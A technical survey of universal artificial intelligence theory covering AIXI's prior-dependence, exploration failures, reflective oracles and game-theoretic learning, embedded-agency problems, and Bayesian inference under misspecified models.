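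$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Since $\xi$ is lower semicomputable and $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to the class. The new mixture still gives every environment a positive weight, so it is also universal, and some reference machine produces it.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both components give the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule never changes these odds. Let $v$ be the value the agent expects from continuing with $\pi$.

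| Component | Weight | Value of following $\pi$ | Value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment $\nu$ | 0.91 | $v$ | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture $\xi$ | 0.09 | $v$ | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | $v$ | at most 0.09 |

The agent keeps to $\pi$ whenever $v$ is above 0.1. Suppose that $\pi$ always presses button A, which gives a reward of 0.2, and that button B would give 1 every time. The agent learns to predict the results of pressing A perfectly and presses it forever, getting 0.8 less than it could at each step. A single press of B would have refuted the punishing environment and left the agent with the ordinary mixture. The agent might risk pressing B if A stopped giving reward and the reward it expected fell low enough.

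The same change of prior hardly affects a predictor. The new mixture gives the old one 1/20 of its weight, so by dominance its total log loss on any data is at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits higher. The agent, however, can act in ways that keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct its prior.

Leike and Hutter work out how a dogmatic prior affects AIXI in some simple tasks. In one, the agent predicts a sequence and gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, which is worse than random guessing but enough to keep an agent with a matching dogmatic prior following it. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts well, because threats about later rewards don't affect it. When the agent chooses among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep it at any machine that pays something.

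In a later version of the proof, Leike pairs every environment with a copy that punishes deviations from $\pi$ and gives the copy a much higher weight. This version does not need a mixture as one of the environments, so a similar prior is possible for many smaller classes, as long as they contain the punishing copies.

### A prior that makes all actions look equal

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior works for an agent whose goal depends only on its first $m$ rewards. Suppose the agent has two actions. The reference machine uses the first $m$ bits of every program to decide when to swap them. If bit $t$ is 1, it swaps the two actions at step $t$. It then passes the resulting action to an ordinary machine, which runs the rest of the program.

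Random programs set the switches at random, so whichever action the agent takes, the ordinary machine is equally likely to receive either one. Earlier observations may reveal earlier switches, but they contain no information about later ones. Even if the agent pressed A a hundred times and got a reward each time, then pressed B a hundred times and got nothing, it would still expect the same from both at the next step. Every policy is optimal under this prior, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

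This machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and it stops working as intended if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps. A predictor using such a machine has a similar problem, because every program has more than $m$ bits, so the bound on wrong guesses is larger than $m$ and guarantees nothing about the first $m$ symbols.

Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural. One way to exclude them would be to choose a standard machine and require short compilers in both directions. For the indifference prior, their bound on the compiler that runs the standard machine on the unnatural one is $m$ bits, which is large if the agent lives long. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, four bits are enough to run the standard machine on the dogmatic one. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the standard machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, but it is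 also short if the policy is "do nothing". This approach also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

### Two standards of optimality that lose their force

Hutter recognized that no loss bound like the one for prediction can hold for an acting agent, and proposed weaker standards. One was Pareto optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy meets it.

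To see why, suppose a rival does better than some policy $\pi$ in one environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. Another environment can replay this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it is not at least as good everywhere. This second environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Even the policy that minimizes expected reward is therefore Pareto optimal in this sense.

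Shane Legg and Hutter proposed another standard in 2007. They define the intelligence of a policy as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi.$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure by definition, and Genewein and colleagues use it as the upper bound. But the score depends on the weights, so AIXI is guaranteed to be the best agent only if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

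If we build AIXI before choosing the intelligence measure, we can look up AIXI's first action and give a weight of 0.999 to an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that action and reward 1 forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. If we fix the measure first, we can give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a policy with nearly the lowest possible score, and AIXI will score almost as badly. There are also measures under which doing nothing is nearly the most intelligent policy.

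Even with one machine for both, a computable agent can score almost as high as AIXI. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight. An agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions for those steps, and then repeats one action forever, scores within 0.01 of AIXI. The table is computable because it is finite, although no program can compute AIXI in general.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their examples give nearly all the weight to one contrived environment, so they do not show that all versions of the measure are equally sensible. A measure based on an ordinary programming language might rank agents reasonably, but the ranking would still depend on the choice of language.

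### The tests that the agent never makes

AIXI can also fail when its prior wasn't chosen to make it fail, because it eventually stops exploring. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) extended this result to every static prior, one that the agent changes only by Bayes' rule. Lattimore and Hutter found this result surprising, because researchers normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration and reward in a principled way.

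As in the example with "up" and "down", another computable world may start to give more reward for an action only after the agent has stopped trying it. AIXI's mixture gives that world positive weight, but too little for the agent to expect that testing the action would gain more reward than it loses.

Orseau's result shows that for any prior, there is an environment in which the agent fails, and a dogmatic prior can make the agent fail in almost any environment. In both cases, the agent never tests an option it believes is worthless or dangerous, so it never gets the data that would correct that belief. A universal prior gives every environment a positive weight, which is enough for a passive predictor, but an agent also needs the weight to be large enough to make it explore.

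Whether another agent could have done better depends on which worlds we consider possible. If the punishing environment is among them, no agent can safely find out whether the threat is real, and the prior only affects which world the agent fails in, as with the two doors. But if every possible world is a row of slot machines, an agent that keeps trying each machine now and then will find the best one, so an agent that never finds it fails because of its prior.

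Leike and Hutter mention one class of environments, ergodic Markov decision processes, in which Bayesian agents succeed with any positive weights on the hypotheses. In these environments, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and no mistake cuts the agent off from the other states for good, so no hypothesis in the class includes permanent punishment. If the agent also becomes more and more far-sighted, its value approaches the optimum.

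### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, calculates how much it could expect to learn from the most informative course of action. If that amount exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, the agent spends a while seeking information instead of reward. With a dogmatic prior, the agent can expect to learn something from deviating, so it will eventually do so and find out whether the threat was real. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal on every reference machine.

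To explore, BayesExp has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If the punishing environment is the true one, this exploration ruins the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration through Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, but this can also lead the agent into a trap.

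Extra exploration may also reduce performance over any period that matters in practice. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested simplified versions of these agents in mazes with hidden reward dispensers. The simplified AIXI behaved as the theory predicts. In one maze of 20 by 20 tiles, it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. In the smaller mazes, it largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps.

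Yet Thompson sampling, which has the better guarantee, usually earned less than AIXI. It would pick one tile as the dispenser's supposed location, walk there and wait. It could also plan only six steps ahead, so it could do nothing useful when the tile was farther away. AIXI kept moving until it found a dispenser. The gap narrowed when both agents could plan ten steps ahead and had the same computing time for each action. A third agent, which values only information, had seen more than 90% of its maze by step 440, but it walked past the dispenser because rewards did not affect its choices.

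Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied another remedy, optimism, in 2012. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its data have not contradicted. A threat of punishment cannot deter it as long as some other such hypothesis predicts more reward. But the class of all computable environments always contains one that fits the data and gives the maximum reward for some untried action, however dangerous. An optimistic agent therefore needs a smaller class of hypotheses, and the risks it will take depend on which ones its designer includes.

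An operator could instead choose the agent's actions during an initial learning phase. If the operator makes an agent with a dogmatic prior deviate once, and a reward follows, the mixture no longer includes the environment that punishes deviation. Unlike the agent, the operator can use human knowledge to decide which tests are safe.

It is hard to know when such a learning phase has lasted long enough. If it lasts 1,000 steps, a punishing environment could copy the ordinary mixture for all of them, whatever the agent does, and punish deviations only afterward. Nothing that happens during the phase would then be evidence against that environment. For any length of phase, some universal prior leaves the agent as dogmatic as before. Some hypotheses are also ones no operator would test, such as that a certain catastrophe brings an enormous reward. The agent leaves the phase with the same odds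 its prior gave that hypothesis relative to an otherwise identical world without that reward.

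## Environments that contain the agent or its equals

A universal prior gives some weight to every lower semicomputable environment. But AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than any of these environments, so an environment that contains a second AIXI agent is not among them. When two AIXI agents interact, realizability fails for both, regardless of which reference machines they use.

### Two AIXI agents playing matching pennies

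In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails in every round. The first player gets a reward of 1 if the pennies match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Suppose both players are AIXI agents that break ties by a fixed rule. The second agent is part of the first agent's environment, and the first agent can tell from each reward which side the second showed. To predict its rewards, the first agent has to predict the second agent's choices.

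If this environment were lower semicomputable, a program could calculate the second agent's choices. It would approximate the probabilities of heads and tails from below until one approximation exceeded 1/2, which must happen because the second agent doesn't randomize. But no program can calculate an AIXI agent's choices, by the diagonal argument about actions, so the environment isn't lower semicomputable.

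The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply to either agent. They may still predict each other well, since the universal mixture predicts some uncomputable streams well, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding the missing policy to each agent's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. If we add the second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses, the first agent's mixture changes, and its best policy may change too. The second agent's hypotheses may not contain this new policy, and adding it may change the second agent's best policy, and so on. A solution needs a class of policies that already contains the best responses of agents that use that class as their hypotheses.

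### Learning to play an equilibrium

Game theorists had already encountered this problem. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only its own. A single round of matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied whether players would reach an equilibrium just by learning about each other.

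*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates the conditions of a theorem proved by Kalai and Lehrer. The players repeat one game forever. Each knows its own rewards, sees everyone's past actions, updates its beliefs about the others by Bayes' rule and maximizes its expected discounted reward. Each player's prior must also contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the players' behaviour eventually gets and stays arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This is because their predictions become accurate, by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, and a best response to accurate predictions is nearly a best response to the real opponents.

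In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small class of policies meets the condition. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. After any defection, the best response is to defect forever. Before that, the player only chooses when to start defecting. The best response is therefore another policy in the class, whatever the player's prior over these policies.

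*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the class no longer contains every best response if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. For example, after both players have defected, a patient player who thinks the other is probably playing tit-for-tat should cooperate, because this loses one point now but gains one point in every later round. No policy in the enlarged class cooperates after both players have defected.

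In 1997 John Nachbar proved that in games such as matching pennies, a player generally cannot both learn to predict every policy in a large class and respond well using a policy from that class. Suppose the first player follows a deterministic policy $\pi$ from the class. If the class allows simple changes such as swapping heads and tails, it also contains an opponent that predicts which side $\pi$ will show and shows the other. A player that can learn to predict every policy in the class can learn to predict this opponent, and could then win every round. But $\pi$ loses every round, so it is not a good response to what the player has learned.

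Nachbar's theorem also covers many randomizing policies, through a condition called purity. This condition requires that, for each randomizing policy in the class, the class contain a deterministic policy that takes only actions that the randomizing policy takes with more than some fixed probability. An opponent that beats the deterministic policy then also beats the randomizing one in a fixed share of rounds. Nachbar concluded that no class can at once satisfy purity, allow simple changes, let players learn to predict each other, and always contain a nearly best response.

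### Reflective oracles

Unlimited computing power doesn't help two players predict each other, even if each can read the other's program. If each runs the other's program to see what it will do, both run forever. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it only answers questions about programs that don't use an oracle, and the opponent's program uses one.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a program $T$, which may flip coins, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given $p$ when run with this oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the true probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

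This last rule prevents a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no".

| Probability that the oracle answers "yes" | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always "no" |
| 0 | 1 | always "yes" |
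| 1/2 | 1/2 | any answer |

The oracle can follow its rules only by answering at random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. If it always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. If it answered "yes" 60% of the time, the program would output 1 only 40% of the time, so the oracle would have to answer "no" every time.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anybody. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

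$$\frac{V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails}) + 1}{2},$$

where $V$ is the expected value of each action, and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent shows heads. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may randomize, and so the agent may too.

When two such agents play one round of matching pennies, let $q$ be the probability that the second shows heads. Heads is then worth $q$ to the first agent, and tails is worth $1-q$. If $q$ is above 1/2, the first agent shows heads for certain, so the second would show tails for certain, making $q$ zero. If $q$ is below 1/2, the first agent shows tails, so the second would show heads, making $q$ one. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent. The same reasoning applies to the first agent, so the oracle's rules require both agents to show heads with probability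 1/2.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any such one-round game, agents who consult a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle therefore also coordinates the agents on one of them.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist doesn't show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues construct one that is limit-computable. They number all possible questions. At stage $k$, a program searches for answers to the first $k$ questions, and these answers must be consistent with what the programs in those questions do in $k$ steps. The search considers only answer probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$, so it can check every candidate in finite time. If a set of answers has no consistent extension at the next stage, the search goes back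 and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the answers eventually settle.

### Bayesian agents with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build a class of environments for an agent like AIXI. The class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can run. Some programs may never produce an output, and the oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, so every environment in the class is a proper probability measure.

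The class contains its own universal mixture. A program with the oracle can also carry out an optimal policy for any environment in the class, including the mixture, because the oracle breaks ties at random. An environment that contains other agents of this kind is therefore also in the class. Each agent's prior gives that environment positive weight, and so has a grain of truth even though the other agents are as powerful as the agent itself.

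This avoids Nachbar's theorem because the class violates purity. One policy in the class, $\pi$, queries the oracle at step $t$ to find which action program number $t$ is more likely to choose, then takes the other. Every deterministic policy in the class has some number $n$, and at step $n$ it takes an action that $\pi$ never takes at that step. This is Putnam's construction again, used here to show that no deterministic member of the class can imitate $\pi$.

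Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another objection in 2001. If we change each reward in matching pennies by a small random real number, with probability 1 no player will find its two actions exactly equal in value. A rational player then never randomizes, so the players either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real numbers cannot occur as rewards in their countable class. The way the oracle completes stalled programs also influences the players' beliefs, which leaves enough freedom to make the two values exactly equal. The reply is consistent, but it means the result relies on exact ties.

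A grain of truth also doesn't ensure good play if the agents have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that don't know they are playing matching pennies. Each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect punishment if it changes its play. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three, which is enough to stop either from risking the punishment. Either could win every round against the other's current play, the first by always showing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads.

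Agents that use Thompson sampling do better because they explore. Leike and colleagues prove that in every computable environment with several such agents, each agent's policy comes within any chosen distance of the best response with a probability that approaches 1 over time. These policies are limit-computable. But they needn't be good responses in situations that never arise, and like all asymptotically optimal policies, they may lead an agent into a trap.

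The 2016 paper stated that convergence for Bayesian players who know the game followed from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof. They construct a policy $\zeta$ within the class that dominates every other policy in it, so a player can use $\zeta$ as its belief about an unknown opponent. Two players who know they are playing repeated matching pennies, and who care almost only about the next round, then come close to choosing heads or tails with equal probability. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the 2016 paper had claimed.

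All of these agents must consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. They suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Without it, the class one player considers might not contain the policy the other follows, so the grain of truth may be missing again.

### When the environment can change the agent

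Reflective oracles let an agent consider environments that contain other agents like itself, but the agent remains outside its own environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is running their mind. AIXI assumes that it will always choose its actions in the same way, whatever happens in the environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an agent inside its world faces different kinds of problems, such as making a map of a territory that includes the map, so an approximate solution to AIXI's problem isn't enough.

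In 2014 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, described how this assumption could harm a machine running AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Heat or a cosmic ray might change the machine's memory. AIXItl may detect that the memory correlates with its calculations, but it treats those calculations as unaffected by changes to the memory. It would therefore use no resources to protect the memory for the sake of its later decisions.

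Commenters replied that the induction part of AIXI can learn a great deal about its body. If a robot runs something like AIXI, programs that simulate such a robot will predict the data well, so the inductor will give them more weight. These programs can even predict what happens after the robot is destroyed, as people can predict events after their own deaths. They can approximate a Solomonoff inductor but cannot reproduce one exactly.

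Soares accepted that AIXI could recognize a machine that behaves like itself. But when AIXI evaluates a plan, it still treats its future actions as free choices in every hypothesis, even one in which the machine has melted. One suggestion was that AIXI might learn to avoid memory errors because low rewards tend to follow them. Soares replied that this would not work in every situation. For example, if the first error is fatal, the agent has no earlier data to learn from.

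Changing the prior weights doesn't correct this, because none of AIXI's hypotheses allow the environment to change AIXI's decision rule. An agent whose hypotheses included such changes could decide from the start to protect its memory, so this failure comes partly from AIXI's assumptions.

Soares's second example is a game that rewards a player for rewriting its own program to commit itself in advance. AIXItl cannot do this if its output controls only a motor or a screen. If its output is connected to its program memory instead, it can replace itself at the first step, and the theorems about AIXItl do not cover the successor. One commenter expected the successor to be useless, but thought the same would happen to any agent that started without detailed knowledge of its surroundings. On this view, a player that Soares designed for the game did better because he knew the rules, and the danger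 of self-rewriting resembles a trap, which no agent can learn about safely.

Another commenter proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine so that it could rewrite the robot's code without destroying itself. AIXItl would output a program, the robot would run it to completion, and a backup would then restore AIXItl. The commenter conceded that the environment might interfere with the backup and that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die.

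### Predicting actions along with observations

An obvious remedy is to let the hypotheses explain the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, which applies the universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the history and updates the hypotheses' weights, which favors those that predicted the action.

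Realizability can fail here too. Computing Joint AIXI's actions is harder than computing any of its hypotheses, so the complete history may follow no lower semicomputable law, even if the environment is trivial. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In one example, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same number as the reward. Ordinary AIXI treats actions as inputs and gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so its total loss from predicting the copies is limited. For at least one uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to a correct copy does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of copies so far tends to zero, although a person would see the pattern at once.

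The missing probability of stalled programs causes this failure. If we rescale the mixture at each step so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to 1, the probability of a correct copy does converge to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think rescaling is unlikely to work in random environments, but the question is open. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence of actions itself. Their results therefore confirm that a guarantee can fail when an agent models its own actions, but not that joint AIXI behaves badly, and they don't cover damage to its memory.

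Wyeth and Hutter favour the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles. This agent's policy is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it can treat its own actions as part of a realizable history. But they see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because that leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own program.

### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

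*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines prediction of the agent's own actions with a grain of truth. The agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which gives probabilities for everything in the agent's history, including its own actions. The agent updates the universes' weights after each action and each observation. If its prior gives the true universe positive weight, the convergence theorem also covers its predictions of its own behaviour.

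An agent's action can then be evidence about other agents. Suppose two copies of one program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the rewards given earlier. An agent that believes the other will make the same choice with probability $s$ expects $2s$ from cooperating and $s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$ from defecting, so it should cooperate if $s$ is above 3/4. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect after learning that it had taken it. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of the action. If the other player cooperates with probability $c$ whatever the agent does, cooperating is worth $2c$ and defecting $1 + 2c$, so a causal reasoner always defects.

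The simplicity prior gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. Two unrelated agents with 1,000-bit programs take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of the same agent take little more than 1,000. Under a universal prior, the agent's policy provably always carries some information about its environment. Averaged over the universes in the prior, an agent that uses this information predicts at least as well as one that treats its policy and its environment as independent.

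The class of universes that agents consider must also contain the agents themselves. Reflective oracles provide one way to construct such a class, and a newer construction, the reflective universal inductor, provides another. This inductor is a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use, and it provably exists. Agents that use it can predict each other consistently, without an endless series of simulations.

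When embedded agents with a grain of truth play a repeated game, they approach what the framework calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of the others. These beliefs are accurate about what happens, but they may be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes. The agents need to meet further conditions to approach an equilibrium in which their policies are also best given the real similarities between them.

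The framework depends on several new assumptions. The prior has to include the true universe, but that universe contains an agent whose behaviour depends on the prior, so changing the prior's weights may also change which universe is the true one. Every possible history must have positive probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't predict what would follow an action it was certain not to take. The agents must also accept evidential reasoning, which causal decision theorists reject. The framework includes this assumption partly because evidential reasoning makes cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models predict by conditioning on what came before.

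Soares's first problem remains for the fully optimal agent, one of the framework's two kinds. This agent predicts its own actions but ignores those predictions when it plans, and assumes instead that it will choose the best action at every future step. It therefore still has no reason to protect its memory for the sake of its later choices. The other kind plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on its predictions of its own behaviour after that. If it gives enough weight to universes in which a damaged memory leads it to act badly, it can take that loss into account and give something up to prevent the damage.

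## What a Bayesian agent does when the truth is outside its hypotheses

When two AIXI agents play each other, or a physical process produces uncomputable digits, the truth may lie outside the agent's hypotheses. The regret bound still holds, but we can't infer from it what the agent will come to believe. Statisticians and economists have worked out what Bayesian agents come to believe in this situation, though for agents with far fewer hypotheses than the universal mixture. They call an agent's model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true.

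### The closest hypothesis wins

Suppose a measure $\mu$ generates each observation independently, and an agent predicts with $\nu$ instead. The relative entropy between them is the extra log loss that the agent should expect per observation:

$$D(\mu\,\|\,\nu) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}.$$

It is zero only if the two agree. (These logarithms are natural, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

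When a Bayesian agent compares two false hypotheses, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, each observation multiplies the odds of $\nu_1$ against $\nu_2$ by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. The log odds are therefore a sum with one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches $D(\mu\|\nu_2) - D(\mu\|\nu_1)$. If $\nu_1$ is closer to the truth, this difference is positive and the odds in its favour grow exponentially. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) uses this argument to motivate its measure of closeness. In 1966, Robert Berk proved the general result that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth.

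For example, suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The relative entropies are about 0.046 and 0.005, so the log-odds in favour of 0.6 grow by about 0.04 per toss. After 1,000 tosses they are typically around 40, or odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1. The agent is practically certain of a false hypothesis. Its posterior weights don't reveal this, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other and makes their weights sum to 1.

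### A fair coin between two wrong hypotheses

If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ to the log-odds for "0.6 heads", and each tail subtracts the same amount, so

$$\text{log-odds} = 0.405 \times (\text{heads} - \text{tails}).$$

After $n$ tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 tosses that is 100, which makes the log-odds about 40. An agent that has seen 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails therefore gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, although the observed frequency is 50.5%.

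The difference is a random walk, and with probability 1 it returns to zero infinitely often. The agent therefore swings forever between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other. The chance that it is less than 99% certain of either one is about 9% at toss 10,000 and below 1% at toss 1,000,000. At nearly every toss its prediction is off by 0.1, which makes its log loss almost 0.03 bits higher on average than that of an even guess.

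*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes the same effect for the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8. It also reports Ziheng Yang's conjecture that this effect explains why Bayesian methods are often overconfident about evolutionary trees.

A wrong model also slows learning when one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, there is about a 10% chance that the agent does not yet favour 0.8 over 0.2 after 50 tosses. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. The delay is temporary with two hypotheses, but if there are infinitely many bad ones, at every point some of them may be ahead by luck.

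### Good hypotheses that lose to lucky ones

Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that this can go on forever. Their learner sees an infinite list of binary features and has to guess a binary label. Classifier number $j$ guesses that the label equals feature $j$. To get a probability from a classifier, the learner assumes that the classifier errs at an unknown rate that doesn't depend on the features.

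In one case of their construction, classifier 0 errs on 20% of the examples and every other classifier errs on 36%. On the 28% of examples that are easy, all the other features equal the label. On the remaining 72%, each of the other features is a coin flip.

After $m$ examples, a given bad classifier has guessed all the hard ones correctly with a probability of about $2^{-0.72m}$. But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one with a perfect record usually turns up among the first $2^{0.72m}$ or so. The prior gives classifier number $k$ a weight of roughly $1/k$, so this lucky classifier starts with a handicap of about 0.720 bits per example. Classifier 0 has a good prior weight, but its mistakes cost it

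$$H(0.2) = -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.722 \text{ bits per example.}$$

In a large enough sample, the lucky classifier therefore gets more weight than the good one. It errs on half of the later hard examples, but by then another classifier with a perfect record has replaced it. The learner keeps erring on 36% of new examples, although it could err on only 20%. The same happens, with a slight change to the construction, to a learner that averages over all the classifiers, even if classifier 0 starts with 99% of the prior weight.

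Another learner succeeds with the same prior and data. It picks the classifier with the smallest value of

$$\text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\text{prior weight}) + \ln m}{2m}}.$$

For the lucky classifier, the first term is 0 and the second is about 0.5. Classifier 0 has a lower sum, close to 0.2, so this learner chooses classifier 0.

Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in linear regression, a far more common method. Their learner predicted a number $Y$ from up to 50 input variables. The true rule was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise. The learner averaged over models that used none of the variables, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, which was true in some runs but not in others. In the runs where it was false, each data point had a 50% chance of being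 replaced by one at which $Y$ and all the inputs were exactly zero. The remaining points had twice the noise variance, which kept the average noise variance the same.

The zero points lie exactly on the rule the learner should find, and that rule is its closest hypothesis in both kinds of run. The learner did very well with constant noise. With the zero points, it favoured models with far too many variables, and its squared error averaged roughly three times that of the best hypothesis up to about the hundredth data point. It eventually recovered, but it did so much later when the researchers allowed 100 variables. They infer that it might never recover with infinitely many variables, but they have not proved this.

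The learner still did well by log loss. Averaging many complicated models gave it extremely confident predictions at the zero points, which lowered its log loss by more than its errors elsewhere raised it. The average had a lower log loss than any single hypothesis but a poor squared error, so a good regret bound did not lead to good predictions of $Y$.

This cannot happen if the hypotheses include every mixture of their predictions, because the learner's average is then itself one of the hypotheses. However, Grünwald and Langford warn that the mixture closest to the truth in relative entropy may classify worse than the best original classifier.

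Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge they chose their data to make Bayesian predictions go wrong, and they leave open how often real data have the same effect. Slower updating restored good predictions in their experiments.

### Wrong models that shape their own data

An agent's actions affect which data it sees, so they can change which hypothesis is closest to the truth. Economists have studied this with a monopolist learning how sales depend on price. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that a monopolist with a wrong model may never settle on one price.

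In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10, and average sales are 42 − 4 × price. The monopolist knows that demand is a straight line, but believes that its intercept is between 33 and 40 and that sales fall by 3 to 3.5 for each unit increase in price.

| Prices charged so far | A best-fitting hypothesis | Expected revenue at price 2 | Expected revenue at price 10 | Next price |
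|---|---|---|---|---|
| only 10 | 37 − 3.5 × price | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| only 2 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| (the truth) | 42 − 4 × price | 68 | 20 | 2 |

Whichever price the monopolist keeps charging, the data eventually favour a hypothesis on which the other price is better.

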